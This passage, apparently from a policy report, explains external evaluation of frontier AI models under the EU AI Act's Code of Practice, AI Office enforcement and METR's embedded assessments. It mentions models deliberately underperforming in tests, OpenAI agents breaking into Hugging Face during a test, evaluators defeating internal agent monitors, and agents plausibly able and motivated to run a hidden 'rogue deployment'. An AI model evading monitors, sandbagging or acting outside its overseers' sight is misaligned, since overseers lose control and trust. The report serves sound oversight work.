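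Before releasing a model, the signatory identifies its systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It must always analyse four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The analysis combines background research, tests of the model, a description of how harm could occur, and an estimate of its probability and severity. External evaluators take part in the tests, which the Code calls model evaluations.

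In a hypothetical example, a company that has signed the Code wants to release a new model. The company's tests show that, without safeguards, the model could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company has trained the model to refuse such requests and added a filter to block any dangerous answers it still gives. It argues that very few amateurs could defeat both safeguards, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

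### The duty to use external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires the signatory to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to the signatory's own staff. The duty applies to each systemic risk separately, so external testing for biological risk does not satisfy the duty for cyberattacks.

External tests must meet the same standards as internal ones. The results must be accurate in the test setting, reasonably indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible. The evaluators must try to bring out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. The tests must also examine the safeguards, in more depth the more the company's safety argument depends on them.

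For the biological risk, the evaluators might first measure how much the model helps amateurs when its safeguards are off, and could then switch the safeguards on and try to defeat them. The company's argument needs both results, but it also needs judgements about how many people would try to misuse the model, how much harm a success would cause, and what level of risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 does not require an outsider to check any of those judgements.

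Testing can still reveal a hazard that the company overlooked. The Code requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour as well as checking answers to set questions. For example, an evaluator might find that the model gives dangerous help only in a long conversation, a weakness that the company's scenarios may have omitted.

The duty in Appendix 3.5 to obtain an external evaluation applies during the full risk assessment, which a signatory must complete before placing a model on the market. The signatory must repeat the assessment if something materially undermines the justification in the Model Report, and normally every six months for its most capable models, but it need not redo parts that are still appropriate. During development, it may use lighter tests without external evaluators. A signatory could therefore use a model only internally for a long time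 before having to obtain an external evaluation.

### Similar models and failed searches

A signatory need not use external evaluators for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Appendix 2 sets three conditions for this:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
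- No known difference between the models, for example in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know enough about the model. Under the Code, a company counts as knowing enough about its own models, and about someone else's if it has the parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and all the other information it would need to assess the model itself. These conditions would have ruled out a comparison like the one with the unfinished French product on the Cambrian line.

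The signatory itself decides whether the model qualifies and justifies the decision in the Model Report. A new flagship will often fail the benchmark condition because it is more capable than its predecessors, so the exemption mainly suits smaller or cheaper versions. One weakness is that a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider has tested it, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Another is that small increases could add up over several models if each one became the reference for the next. Under the rail rules, a proposer must consider recent minor changes together, but Appendix 2 has no express rule of that kind.

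The other exemption applies when a signatory fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early and promptly notifying any it finds. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days. The signatory may then release the model without external evaluation, but must consider the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In the biological example, it might strengthen the filter to leave a wider safety margin.

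Because the exemption's wording is "fail to appoint" rather than "fail to find", a company might claim it after finding a good evaluator but failing to agree on a contract. The company has to explain in the Model Report how it met the condition, so the AI Office could question whether the search was genuine.

### Qualifications, independence and resources

External evaluators need experience of testing models and significant expertise in the relevant risk. They also need suitable information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets if their work requires access to them. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of relevant experience for evaluation teams, such as holding a PhD, having designed a widely used test, or having worked in the field for three years. The Code does not require evaluators to be accredited. The signatory chooses the evaluator and explains its choice in the Model Report.

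The glossary defines "independent external" as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. An evaluator must also be "otherwise free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions", with protections including "contractual safeguards" and "suitable conflict of interest policies". This excludes the signatory's own staff, even those in a separate department. A firm that earns nearly all its income from one developer is surely financially dependent on it, but the definition sets no limit on fees. It also does not expressly exclude someone who helped to design the model's safeguards and now tests them, although a good conflict of interest policy should.

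Evaluators are entitled to "adequate access, information, time, and other resources", which Appendix 3.4 describes:

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes the version with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its internal activity. Without the unprotected version, evaluators in the biological example could not tell a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one that refuses to share it.
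- **Information.** Evaluators should receive the model's specifications, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results, as appropriate for the risk and the method.
- **Time.** The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power, staff and engineering support.** The budget must allow for long or repeated runs and for fixing software faults that make the model seem less capable than it is.

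If a company spends 20 business days looking for evaluators and then allows 20 more for testing, it needs to start at least eight weeks before release, plus time to negotiate a contract. Evaluators who might gain access to an unreleased model's parameters may also have to pass background checks.

The company must not store or analyse what the evaluators type or what the model answers unless the evaluators expressly permit it. Otherwise it could learn which questions they ask and train the model to pass. The list of information does not mention the company's description of how an attack might happen, its estimate of the harm or a draft of the Model Report. Evaluators can ask for these, but the Code gives them no clear right to see them.

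### Testing after release

Measure 3.5 separately provides for external evaluation once a model is on the market. The signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They must also have access to the model's written reasoning where it is available. The signatory publishes its criteria for selecting applicants. It may again claim an exemption if the model is similarly safe or safer.

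These evaluators choose more of their own questions and have better protection than those who work before release. The company may not sue them, block their accounts or otherwise retaliate legally or technically for their testing or publications. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse private data, endanger the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. If an evaluator found a way round the filter, the company would usually have up to six weeks to fix it before the evaluator could publish.

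Appendix 3.5 contains no equivalent ban on retaliating against evaluators who work before release, so any protection has to come from their contract. A company that dislikes their conclusions could presumably decline to hire them for its next model, if it found another qualified evaluator or met the conditions for an exemption.

### What the company must report

The AI Office learns about external evaluation mainly from the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, the company must describe "whether and how" the evaluators' input informed its decision to proceed, but it does not have to follow their advice. If they defeated the filter, the company could still release the model, but it would have to justify to the AI Office its judgment that the biological risk was acceptable.

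Under Measure 7.3, the company reports the results of all model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, it provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and must supply more if the AI Office asks. It also describes the access and resources the evaluators received, or arranges for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly. The AI Office could therefore learn that evaluators had only three days, or never had access to the model without its safeguards.

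Measure 7.4 requires the company to include in its Model Report "any available reports" from the external evaluators, subject to confidentiality obligations. The evaluators keep control over whether to publish their findings. There may be no report to include, because Appendix 3.5 does not oblige anyone to write one. If no external evaluator took part, the company must explain which exemption it used.

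The AI Office normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must contain the justification and the account of how external input affected the decision, but it need not include the evaluators' own reports. For up to three weeks after release, the AI Office may have only the company's account of the external input.

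### External assurance and security reviews

Commitment 8 of the Code covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 includes a responsibility called assurance, which means telling the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes and safeguards are adequate. The assurance must be internal "and, as appropriate, external", for example from third-party auditors.

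In the biological example, an auditor with this task could look beyond the tests and ask whether the company had a sound method for estimating the harm, whether the filter was adequate, and whether managers had ignored inconvenient results. But the Code does not require the auditor to judge the Model Report, and the auditor's conclusions go to the board. The phrase "as appropriate" gives the company considerable discretion, though the glossary limits it by defining "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating risk. A company whose own auditors know nothing about biology would struggle to argue that it needed no outside help.

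The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how to interpret Commitment 8 and what developers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification. The study analyses the commitment's wording, context and purpose, relates the measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives developers a detailed checklist. It lists assurance as one of four responsibilities that a company must allocate. The others are overseeing risk, owning risk, and supporting and monitoring risk management. The study cannot amend the Code, which still requires external assurance only "as appropriate". A company may therefore have no external assurance even if external evaluators have tested its model thoroughly.

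Under a separate provision for security, Appendix 4.5, the company obtains regular independent reviews, as appropriate, if its own experts cannot adequately judge whether its security works. Security matters to the biological argument because anyone who stole the parameters could run the model without the filter. The company also includes any available report from these reviewers in the Model Report. It may replace the reviews with another measure that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change.

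### How the task changed during drafting

The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", which could include a review of the developer's own evidence, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. In December 2024, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which went further. Its commitment to "external risk assessment" covered the whole period from development to use. Before release, outsiders would carry out "relevant parts of risk assessment", a process that included identifying and analysing risks and collecting evidence from tests.

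Three other provisions in that draft came closer to checking the whole safety argument. The drafters encouraged developers to have outsiders assess the Framework and Model Reports "holistically". A developer that disagreed with an outsider's conclusion or recommendation would have had to say so in the Model Report. One possible performance indicator was a positive opinion from an external auditor on whether the Framework was adequate or whether the developer had followed it.

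The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, dropped the performance indicators. Developers would obtain "independent external systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations" before releasing a model, unless the model was sufficiently safe. External assessors would still do more than test the model. Küsters complained in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the role of external evaluations remained unclear.

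By July 2025, the duty of external evaluation before release covered only model evaluations, which are narrower than systemic risk assessment. The final glossary defines systemic risk assessment as identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, and a model evaluation as one technique used in that process. The encouragement to seek a holistic review and the explicit duty to report disagreements were gone. External assurance under Measure 8.1 is the closest remaining provision to a general review. The second draft had promised that evaluators working before or after release could report independently and without retaliation. The final text bans retaliation only against those who work after release.

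The final text is stricter in some ways. The second draft's phrase "relevant parts" was vague, and a developer might have satisfied that draft with tests alone. The draft also required outsiders only if the developer could not show that its model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. Under the final text, external evaluation is the default for every systemic risk, and a developer can no longer avoid it merely by pointing to a competitor's product it knows little about. More models should therefore undergo some external testing, though the testers have a smaller task.

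The drafters did not publicly attribute the narrower task to any one objection. In their statement with the final text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they mentioned "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in general terms. They were more specific in their notes on the second draft, reporting that developers had complained that there were too few assessors and that mandatory assessment could turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime", while other groups wanted mandatory tests before every release.

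### The argument over a mandate

Industry objections continued after the third draft. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some technology industry bodies called the draft's external risk assessments "burdensome". The fullest statement of the objections is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper that reached the German economics ministry in April 2025. Matching timestamps in the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) suggest that the paper was submitted by Microsoft's German subsidiary, which would have a direct interest in the outcome.

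The paper argues that few experts can assess systemic risk at the level of the model, that the science of AI evaluation is young, and that nobody has established criteria for judging whether an external test is valid. It concludes that requiring external assessment would use limited safety resources without clear benefit. It proposes only encouraging such assessment before release, and only if the model adds risk, the developer lacks expertise and a qualified assessor is available.

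Its legal argument is that recital 114, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lets developers choose internal or external testing as appropriate. The Code's drafters thought they could specify when external assessment was appropriate, and said this fitted their own interpretation of the recital. The industry reading has some support in the Act, because Article 55 does not expressly require external assessment. It is a weaker objection to the Code, because developers may refuse to sign it. In October 2026, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* called external evaluators "a key element" in meeting Article 55, so a developer that relies on the industry reading can expect questions.

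The policy researchers Soder and Oueslati replied to the industry's objections in a March 2025 position statement, *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*. They argue that testers have wide discretion over how to test a model, so a developer can bias the outcome in its own favour, and they compare internal testing to writing and grading one's own exam. They also argue that a mandate would help small businesses that build products on these models, because these businesses lack the bargaining power to demand evidence of safety themselves.

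They overstate their legal comparison when they say the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries. European rail law, for example, allows in-house assessment bodies. Their argument about discretion is stronger. The science is new, and if nobody knows which test is right, a developer has more freedom to choose one that its model will pass. Unreliable methods also weaken internal tests, so they are a reason to improve testing rather than to leave it all to the developer.

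The shortage of assessors is a more practical objection. Soder and Oueslati expected that a mandate would attract new firms, and proposed an exemption when a four-week search finds no assessor. There is now a little evidence on supply. In 2026, the AI Office selected 20 organisations with experience of evaluating general-purpose AI models for a workshop, more than the roughly 5 to 15 developers that the Code's drafters had assumed would fall under the systemic risk rules. But some of the 20 may be unable to test for biological risk, and others may depend financially on a developer.

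External assessment could also give false reassurance. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important ways AI causes harm, or protect companies more than people. In the biological example, a favourable report on the filter would not show whether the company had underestimated the number of attackers.

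The final Code adopted much of what Soder and Oueslati wanted. It makes external evaluation the default, and its suggested 20-business-day search for evaluators matches the four weeks they proposed. They had described third-party assessment as both tests and a review of the developer's risk management, but Appendix 3.5 requires only the tests. They had also asked the AI Office to accredit evaluators. The Code contains no accreditation scheme, but the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence.

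## How the EU AI Office checks providers and their evaluators

A provider, the AI Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the EU market, does not need the AI Office's approval before release. Nobody has to accept a Code signatory's Model Report before release either, whereas an offshore safety case in Britain does need acceptance. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the signatory sends an interim report first. The signatory sends any later update within five business days of confirming it.

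The AI Office should at least know about the model before its release. Article 52 of the Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's test for systemic risk, which can happen during training. The notice need not contain a safety argument, so for some months the AI Office may know about a model without knowing why its developer thinks it is safe.

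### From a doubtful report to a fine

Suppose the company in the biological weapons example releases its model, and the AI Office doubts the claim in the company's Model Report that very few amateurs could defeat both safeguards.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires the company to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. It could ask for the external evaluators' full results, the company's estimate of how many people would try to misuse the model, and the calculation behind that estimate. The evaluators may never have read the estimate or the calculation, although both are part of the safety argument.

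Article 92 allows the AI Office, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states, to evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Office can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) states that the power extends to models that are not yet on the market. But the Act does not require providers to wait for the result before releasing a model.

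The Commission must set detailed rules for these evaluations in secondary legislation. It had begun preparing by spring 2025, when members of an EU network of model evaluators reviewed one another's assessments at a workshop (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations*). A draft of March 2026 would let the Commission require a developer to switch off logging during an evaluation, much as the Code bans companies from recording what external evaluators type. In its comments on the draft, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argued that the Commission's ability to detect systemic risks depended on specific kinds of access, and asked for these to be written into the rules.

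Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk, for example by strengthening the filter, if the Commission's evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. It can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company may offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding.

Article 101 backs these requests with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose a fine if a developer intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to the model, or fails to take a measure requested under Article 93. It must take into account any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. These provisions apply only to the developer, so the Commission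 cannot use them to fine an external evaluator for careless work, and HSE is in a similar position with offshore verifiers.

The AI Office has these powers but must still decide which questions to ask. Martino Lena argues that many decisions in a developer's safety work are value judgements that look like technical method, and that nobody requires the developer to label them as judgements. For example, when OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. This was the cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it in its published account of the model. A developer that counted refusals as failures would report a less capable model from the same answers. Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which such choices arise, so that every developer has to state what it chose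 and the AI Office can compare those choices.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. They can also send one about a model that seems to meet the test for systemic risk although its developer has not said so. They must give reasons for each alert. An alert does not oblige the Commission to act, but it is one of the grounds for an evaluation under Article 92. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work.

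The Commission appoints up to 60 panel members for renewable two-year terms. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that members may not be employed by a developer or have a contract with one during their term, and that their declarations of interest are public. These rules are stricter than the Code's rule for external evaluators, who normally work under a contract with the developer whose model they test.

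### The first requests for information

The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Around the same time, the AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened three channels for outsiders. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes the channels: a complaint tool for anyone, a separate route for companies that build products on a model, and a confidential whistleblower tool for people who work with AI developers. Going by this description, an external evaluator who thought a developer had misreported its findings might be able to use the whistleblower tool. This could matter because the Code does not expressly ban retaliation against evaluators who test models before release.

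Critics already thought the AI Office was too passive. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI developers in the EU, had found supervision very cooperative until then. He took the requests as a sign that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready, and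 either to have signed the Code or to be complying in another way.

Most public information about the questions comes from Euractiv's interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI. The Commission also asked how much access they give external evaluators, how they take outside safety recommendations into account, and how they monitor how their models are used after release. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright.

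The question about evaluators' access is a little surprising, because the Code already requires signatories to explain it to the AI Office. Their explanations may have lacked detail, or the recipients may have included companies that had not signed. Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but said they included some developers of the most advanced models. She said others received nothing because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. Whether a company received a request is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the Commission had concerns about it.

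A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine if it still does not reply. None of the answers appears to have become public by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers gave their evaluators the access described in the Code, or whether the answers satisfied the AI Office.

### A score for external evaluators

When a signatory says it used "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", the AI Office has to decide whether that is true. The Code's criteria leave much to judgement. For example, two officials could easily disagree about whether an evaluator that earns 30% of its income from one developer is financially dependent on that developer.

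On 12 June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited individuals and organisations to an AI Office workshop on the standards that evaluators should meet when a developer engages them. Applicants had nine days to reply. They could qualify if they had evaluated models and their systemic risks, including by testing safeguards, or had written influential work on such evaluations. Some of the 20 organisations that the AI Office selected therefore probably do not test models themselves.

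Representatives of 19 organisations attended the online workshop on 15 July. The AI Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In its account of the event, published on 21 October with a written report, the European Commission describes the two headings in general terms:

- **Qualification.** Evaluators should know the field concerned, such as biology, and have the skills to evaluate a model for systemic risk.
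- **Independence.** Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence.

That account gives no point values, weights or pass mark. It refers to "developing and communicating (parts of)" a scoring system, so the AI Office may keep some of it confidential. This could be justified, because a developer that knew every threshold could choose an evaluator that only just met them. But an evaluator that does not know the criteria cannot easily correct its weaknesses or contest a low score.

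The Commission reports that participants welcomed the proposal but had questions and concerns. They wanted the scoring system clarified and made suggestions, particularly about the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in the report.

Independence would be difficult to score on a scale because the Code allows an external evaluator "no" dependence on the developer, a condition that the evaluator either meets or fails. If the AI Office added the marks for qualification and independence together, an excellent team of biologists that relied on one developer for its income could outscore a less experienced team with no such tie. To stay consistent with the Code, the system would need a minimum for independence that expertise could not offset.

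### The legal force of the scores

The October report sets out the AI Office's current views, which the Commission says may change as the field develops. It is not legislation and does not amend the Code, so a developer does not break the law merely by hiring an evaluator that would score badly.

The scores could still influence developers, because the body that devised them also judges whether developers comply with the Act. If the AI Office considered the evaluators of the biological safeguards unqualified, it could give their results little weight and ask the company for more evidence under Article 91, or test the model itself. If it concluded that the company's whole assessment of the risk fell short of Article 55, the Commission could fine the company. The company could defend itself by showing that its evaluators were competent regardless of their score, but a cautious developer would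 probably prefer to choose an evaluator that the AI Office is likely to approve of.

As the Commission describes it, the scoring system is a way for the AI Office to judge evaluators and to let others know roughly how it does so. It is not accreditation of the kind that European rail law provides for, and the description mentions no certificate, public register or continuing surveillance. A developer therefore still has to assess an evaluator itself before signing a contract, and may learn only after releasing its model that the AI Office disagrees with its assessment.

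The scores also don't cover the requirements for the scientific panel or for the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint under Article 92, because the June call excluded them.

### Who should grade embedded evaluators

On 27 November the AI Office announced a second workshop, which it will hold online in January 2027, on embedded evaluation (also called embedded assessment). In an embedded evaluation, outsiders have employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. A few outside groups have already done this.

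The second call, the European Commission's *Call for participants*, asks what qualifications such evaluators would need beyond those discussed in July. It also asks whether there should be public tiers of qualification and who could grade the evaluators, giving "a regulator such as the AI Office" as an example. A public grade would be closer to accreditation than the October scoring system is, because developers could consult it before choosing an evaluator. But if an evaluator that the AI Office had graded highly missed a serious danger, the AI Office would have a reason to play down the failure. On European railways, the national accreditation body usually judges the assessor while the safety authority judges the railway, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

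Evaluators may also be hard to grade when their work is confidential. An evaluator's best evidence of competence may be a report that its client will not let it share, so a grading system based on published work would favour academics over people who had spent months working inside a company.

The AI Office also asks whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally, its training data, its monitoring systems and its incident records, and whether they should stay continuously or visit periodically. It asks how to settle a dispute if the evaluators want to widen their assessment halfway through, on what grounds a company might delay or redact a report, and whether the evaluators should state if the missing material affects their conclusions. To protect independence, participants in the workshop may consider rotating individual evaluators and imposing a cooling-off period,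 presumably to limit moves between evaluators and the companies they assess.

Applicants must submit a proposal. The AI Office will choose participants based on these proposals and combine them into a discussion document. It cites the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, as an illustration. The letter asks companies to let several organisations assess their models, their serious incidents and their practices in training, oversight and safeguards. Under its conditions, evaluators may not have other significant commercial business with AI developers or accept payment that depends on their findings. They should keep full editorial control, and companies should let them disclose where they disagree with one another or with the company's own staff. An assessment on these terms would cover much more of the safety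 argument than the pre-release tests the Code requires.

### Hungary's proposal for EU teams inside developers

The outsiders in all these arrangements need the developer's invitation or, if they act for the Commission, a formal request. In October 2026 the Hungarian government published an informal discussion paper suggesting a more intrusive arrangement, a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*, reports that these experts could join a developer's work during development and testing, assess the risks and, if necessary, slow down or stop the development of a model they considered dangerous.

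Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, promoted the idea on 1 December before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had also called for independent outside experts during development and testing. But Tanács thinks voluntary commitments by companies are not enough and governments have to take over such initiatives.

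The power to stop development is the important difference. An external evaluator under the Code can only report its findings, and Article 93 provides for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, all of which concern its availability on the market. A team that could halt training would almost certainly need new legislation, and the EU would have to work out how to enforce a halt against a company that trains its models in the United States. The team would also need people who can judge an unfinished model at short notice, and developers already compete to hire them.

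## External assessments of frontier AI carried out so far

Outsiders have so far assessed the most advanced AI models at the developers' invitation, usually by testing a nearly finished model remotely shortly before its release. A few engagements have gone further. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, carried out the best documented of these. Since 2025 it has reviewed Anthropic's written arguments that its models pose little risk, and in 2026 it sent staff to work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

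### Tests before release

Three leading developers promise external evaluation in looser terms than the Code requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety policies provide for it "as appropriate", and OpenAI's "when available and feasible".

In 2026 METR published its own summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, so readers don't have to rely on the developers' accounts of what METR found. Charnock and colleagues list several kinds of model that outsiders receive: versions about to go on sale, versions with safeguards removed (which METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio have tested), and the most capable models that companies run internally.

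Evaluators have often had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time. Three days can be enough to find a dangerous ability, but finding none in that time is weak evidence that the model lacks one, because the evaluator has had little chance to repair faulty tests or try a second approach. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports wider doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

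It is harder to tell whether external tests affect releases. Readers can learn from a published summary what the evaluator found, but not whether a worse result would have stopped the developer from releasing the model. The Code requires signatories to explain this to the AI Office. The public can see some of this in one older case. In October 2025 METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, together with what OpenAI did in response. METR commented on OpenAI's methods as well as on the model.

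Developers can also turn an evaluator away. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute. Two weeks later, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month. METR published its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. The Code lets signatories choose their evaluators, so a developer may refuse one and invite another, but the developer then decides both who examines the model and what they see.

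### Three levels of access

The Code entitles evaluators to "adequate" access, information and time, and often uses the word "appropriate" to indicate how much. It says an appropriate measure may follow best practice, the state of the art or a more innovative process. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues tried to give "appropriate" a concrete meaning by matching each of these three to a level of access to the model and of information about it.

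At the first level, AL1, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. They learn little about how the developer built or tested it. Engineers call this black-box access. In the invented biological weapons example, evaluators with AL1 could prove that the safeguards are flawed if they got past the filter. If the company also gave them a version without safeguards, they could estimate how much dangerous help the model can give. They could not confidently rule out a danger, because the model might know things their questions did not bring out. The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models.

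AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals ("grey-box" access) and substantial information, which might cover the safeguards and the developer's own results. Evaluators might see, for instance, the probability that the model assigned to each possible next word. If it answered a question wrongly, those probabilities could show that it had come close to giving the right answer, and evaluators would need fewer repeated runs to estimate its capabilities. They can also use the developer's results to identify and examine areas the developer did not. They can draw firmer conclusions about the current model, but may still be unable to find out what it could do after further training. Charnock and colleagues would use this level for models significantly more capable than their predecessors.

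At AL3, evaluators have "white-box" access, which lets them examine all of the model's internal activity and retrain it. They also receive comprehensive information. They could train the biological model to stop refusing and see whether it then revealed dangerous knowledge. If it did not after a serious attempt, that would be much better evidence of safety than a refusal. The paper recommends AL3 for large jumps in capability and for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. AL3 is also the riskiest level for the developer, because a careless or malicious evaluator could leak the model's parameters or misuse an unprotected version.

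The weakest part of the scheme is that it labels AL1, which is black-box access with minimal information, "best practice". A company could use that label to argue against offering more. The label seems too generous for a model with a serious biological risk, because the Code's list of suitable access includes the model's internal activity and its least protected version. The levels are a proposal, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change.

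Even AL3 gives an evaluator access only to a model, but much of a safety argument concerns the company. An evaluator who can read every number inside the biological model still doesn't know whether anyone at the company reviews the filter's alarms.

### METR's work inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In March 2026 METR piloted what Charnock and colleagues call the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee worked at Anthropic for three weeks and tried to defeat part of the system that monitors AI agents inside the company. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running code.) An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It was a one-off, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

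METR gave Anthropic its full findings privately and then published an account on 26 March. Charnock and colleagues cite it as an example of a public evaluation with sensitive details redacted. On payment, METR says AI companies have supplied access and tokens in its partnerships. Tokens are the units in which the companies meter the use of their models. METR also has its own funding, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. But free use of a model still has some value, and only the developer can provide it.

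In this pilot and in a similar exercise at OpenAI later in the year, the evaluators found previously unknown weaknesses in the companies' monitoring. METR thought one of them would be far from obvious to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that some faults are visible only from inside, which is the main argument for embedded assessment. At Anthropic, one person examined part of one protective system, much as an offshore verifier examines a single critical element, so the pilot did not assess the company's safety as a whole. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's later account of the exercise does not mention any assessment of how staff handled the alarms that the monitors raised.

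METR's other deep engagements differed in what they covered and in what limited them:

| Engagement | What the evaluators examined | People, time and access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Capabilities, alignment and monitoring of the most advanced internal models | Internal models, non-public information and answers to a detailed questionnaire | Partly dependent on what the companies reported |
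| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Agents' behaviour during the break-in at Hugging Face | METR and Redwood Research on site for six days | No chance to question the model involved |
| OpenAI, published October 2026 | Monitoring of internal agents for misaligned behaviour | One person from each of the same two organisations, for three weeks | One protective system |

The four-company assessment reached the broadest conclusion. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without people knowing. METR could publish this without the companies' approval, and it thanked them for allowing more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received.

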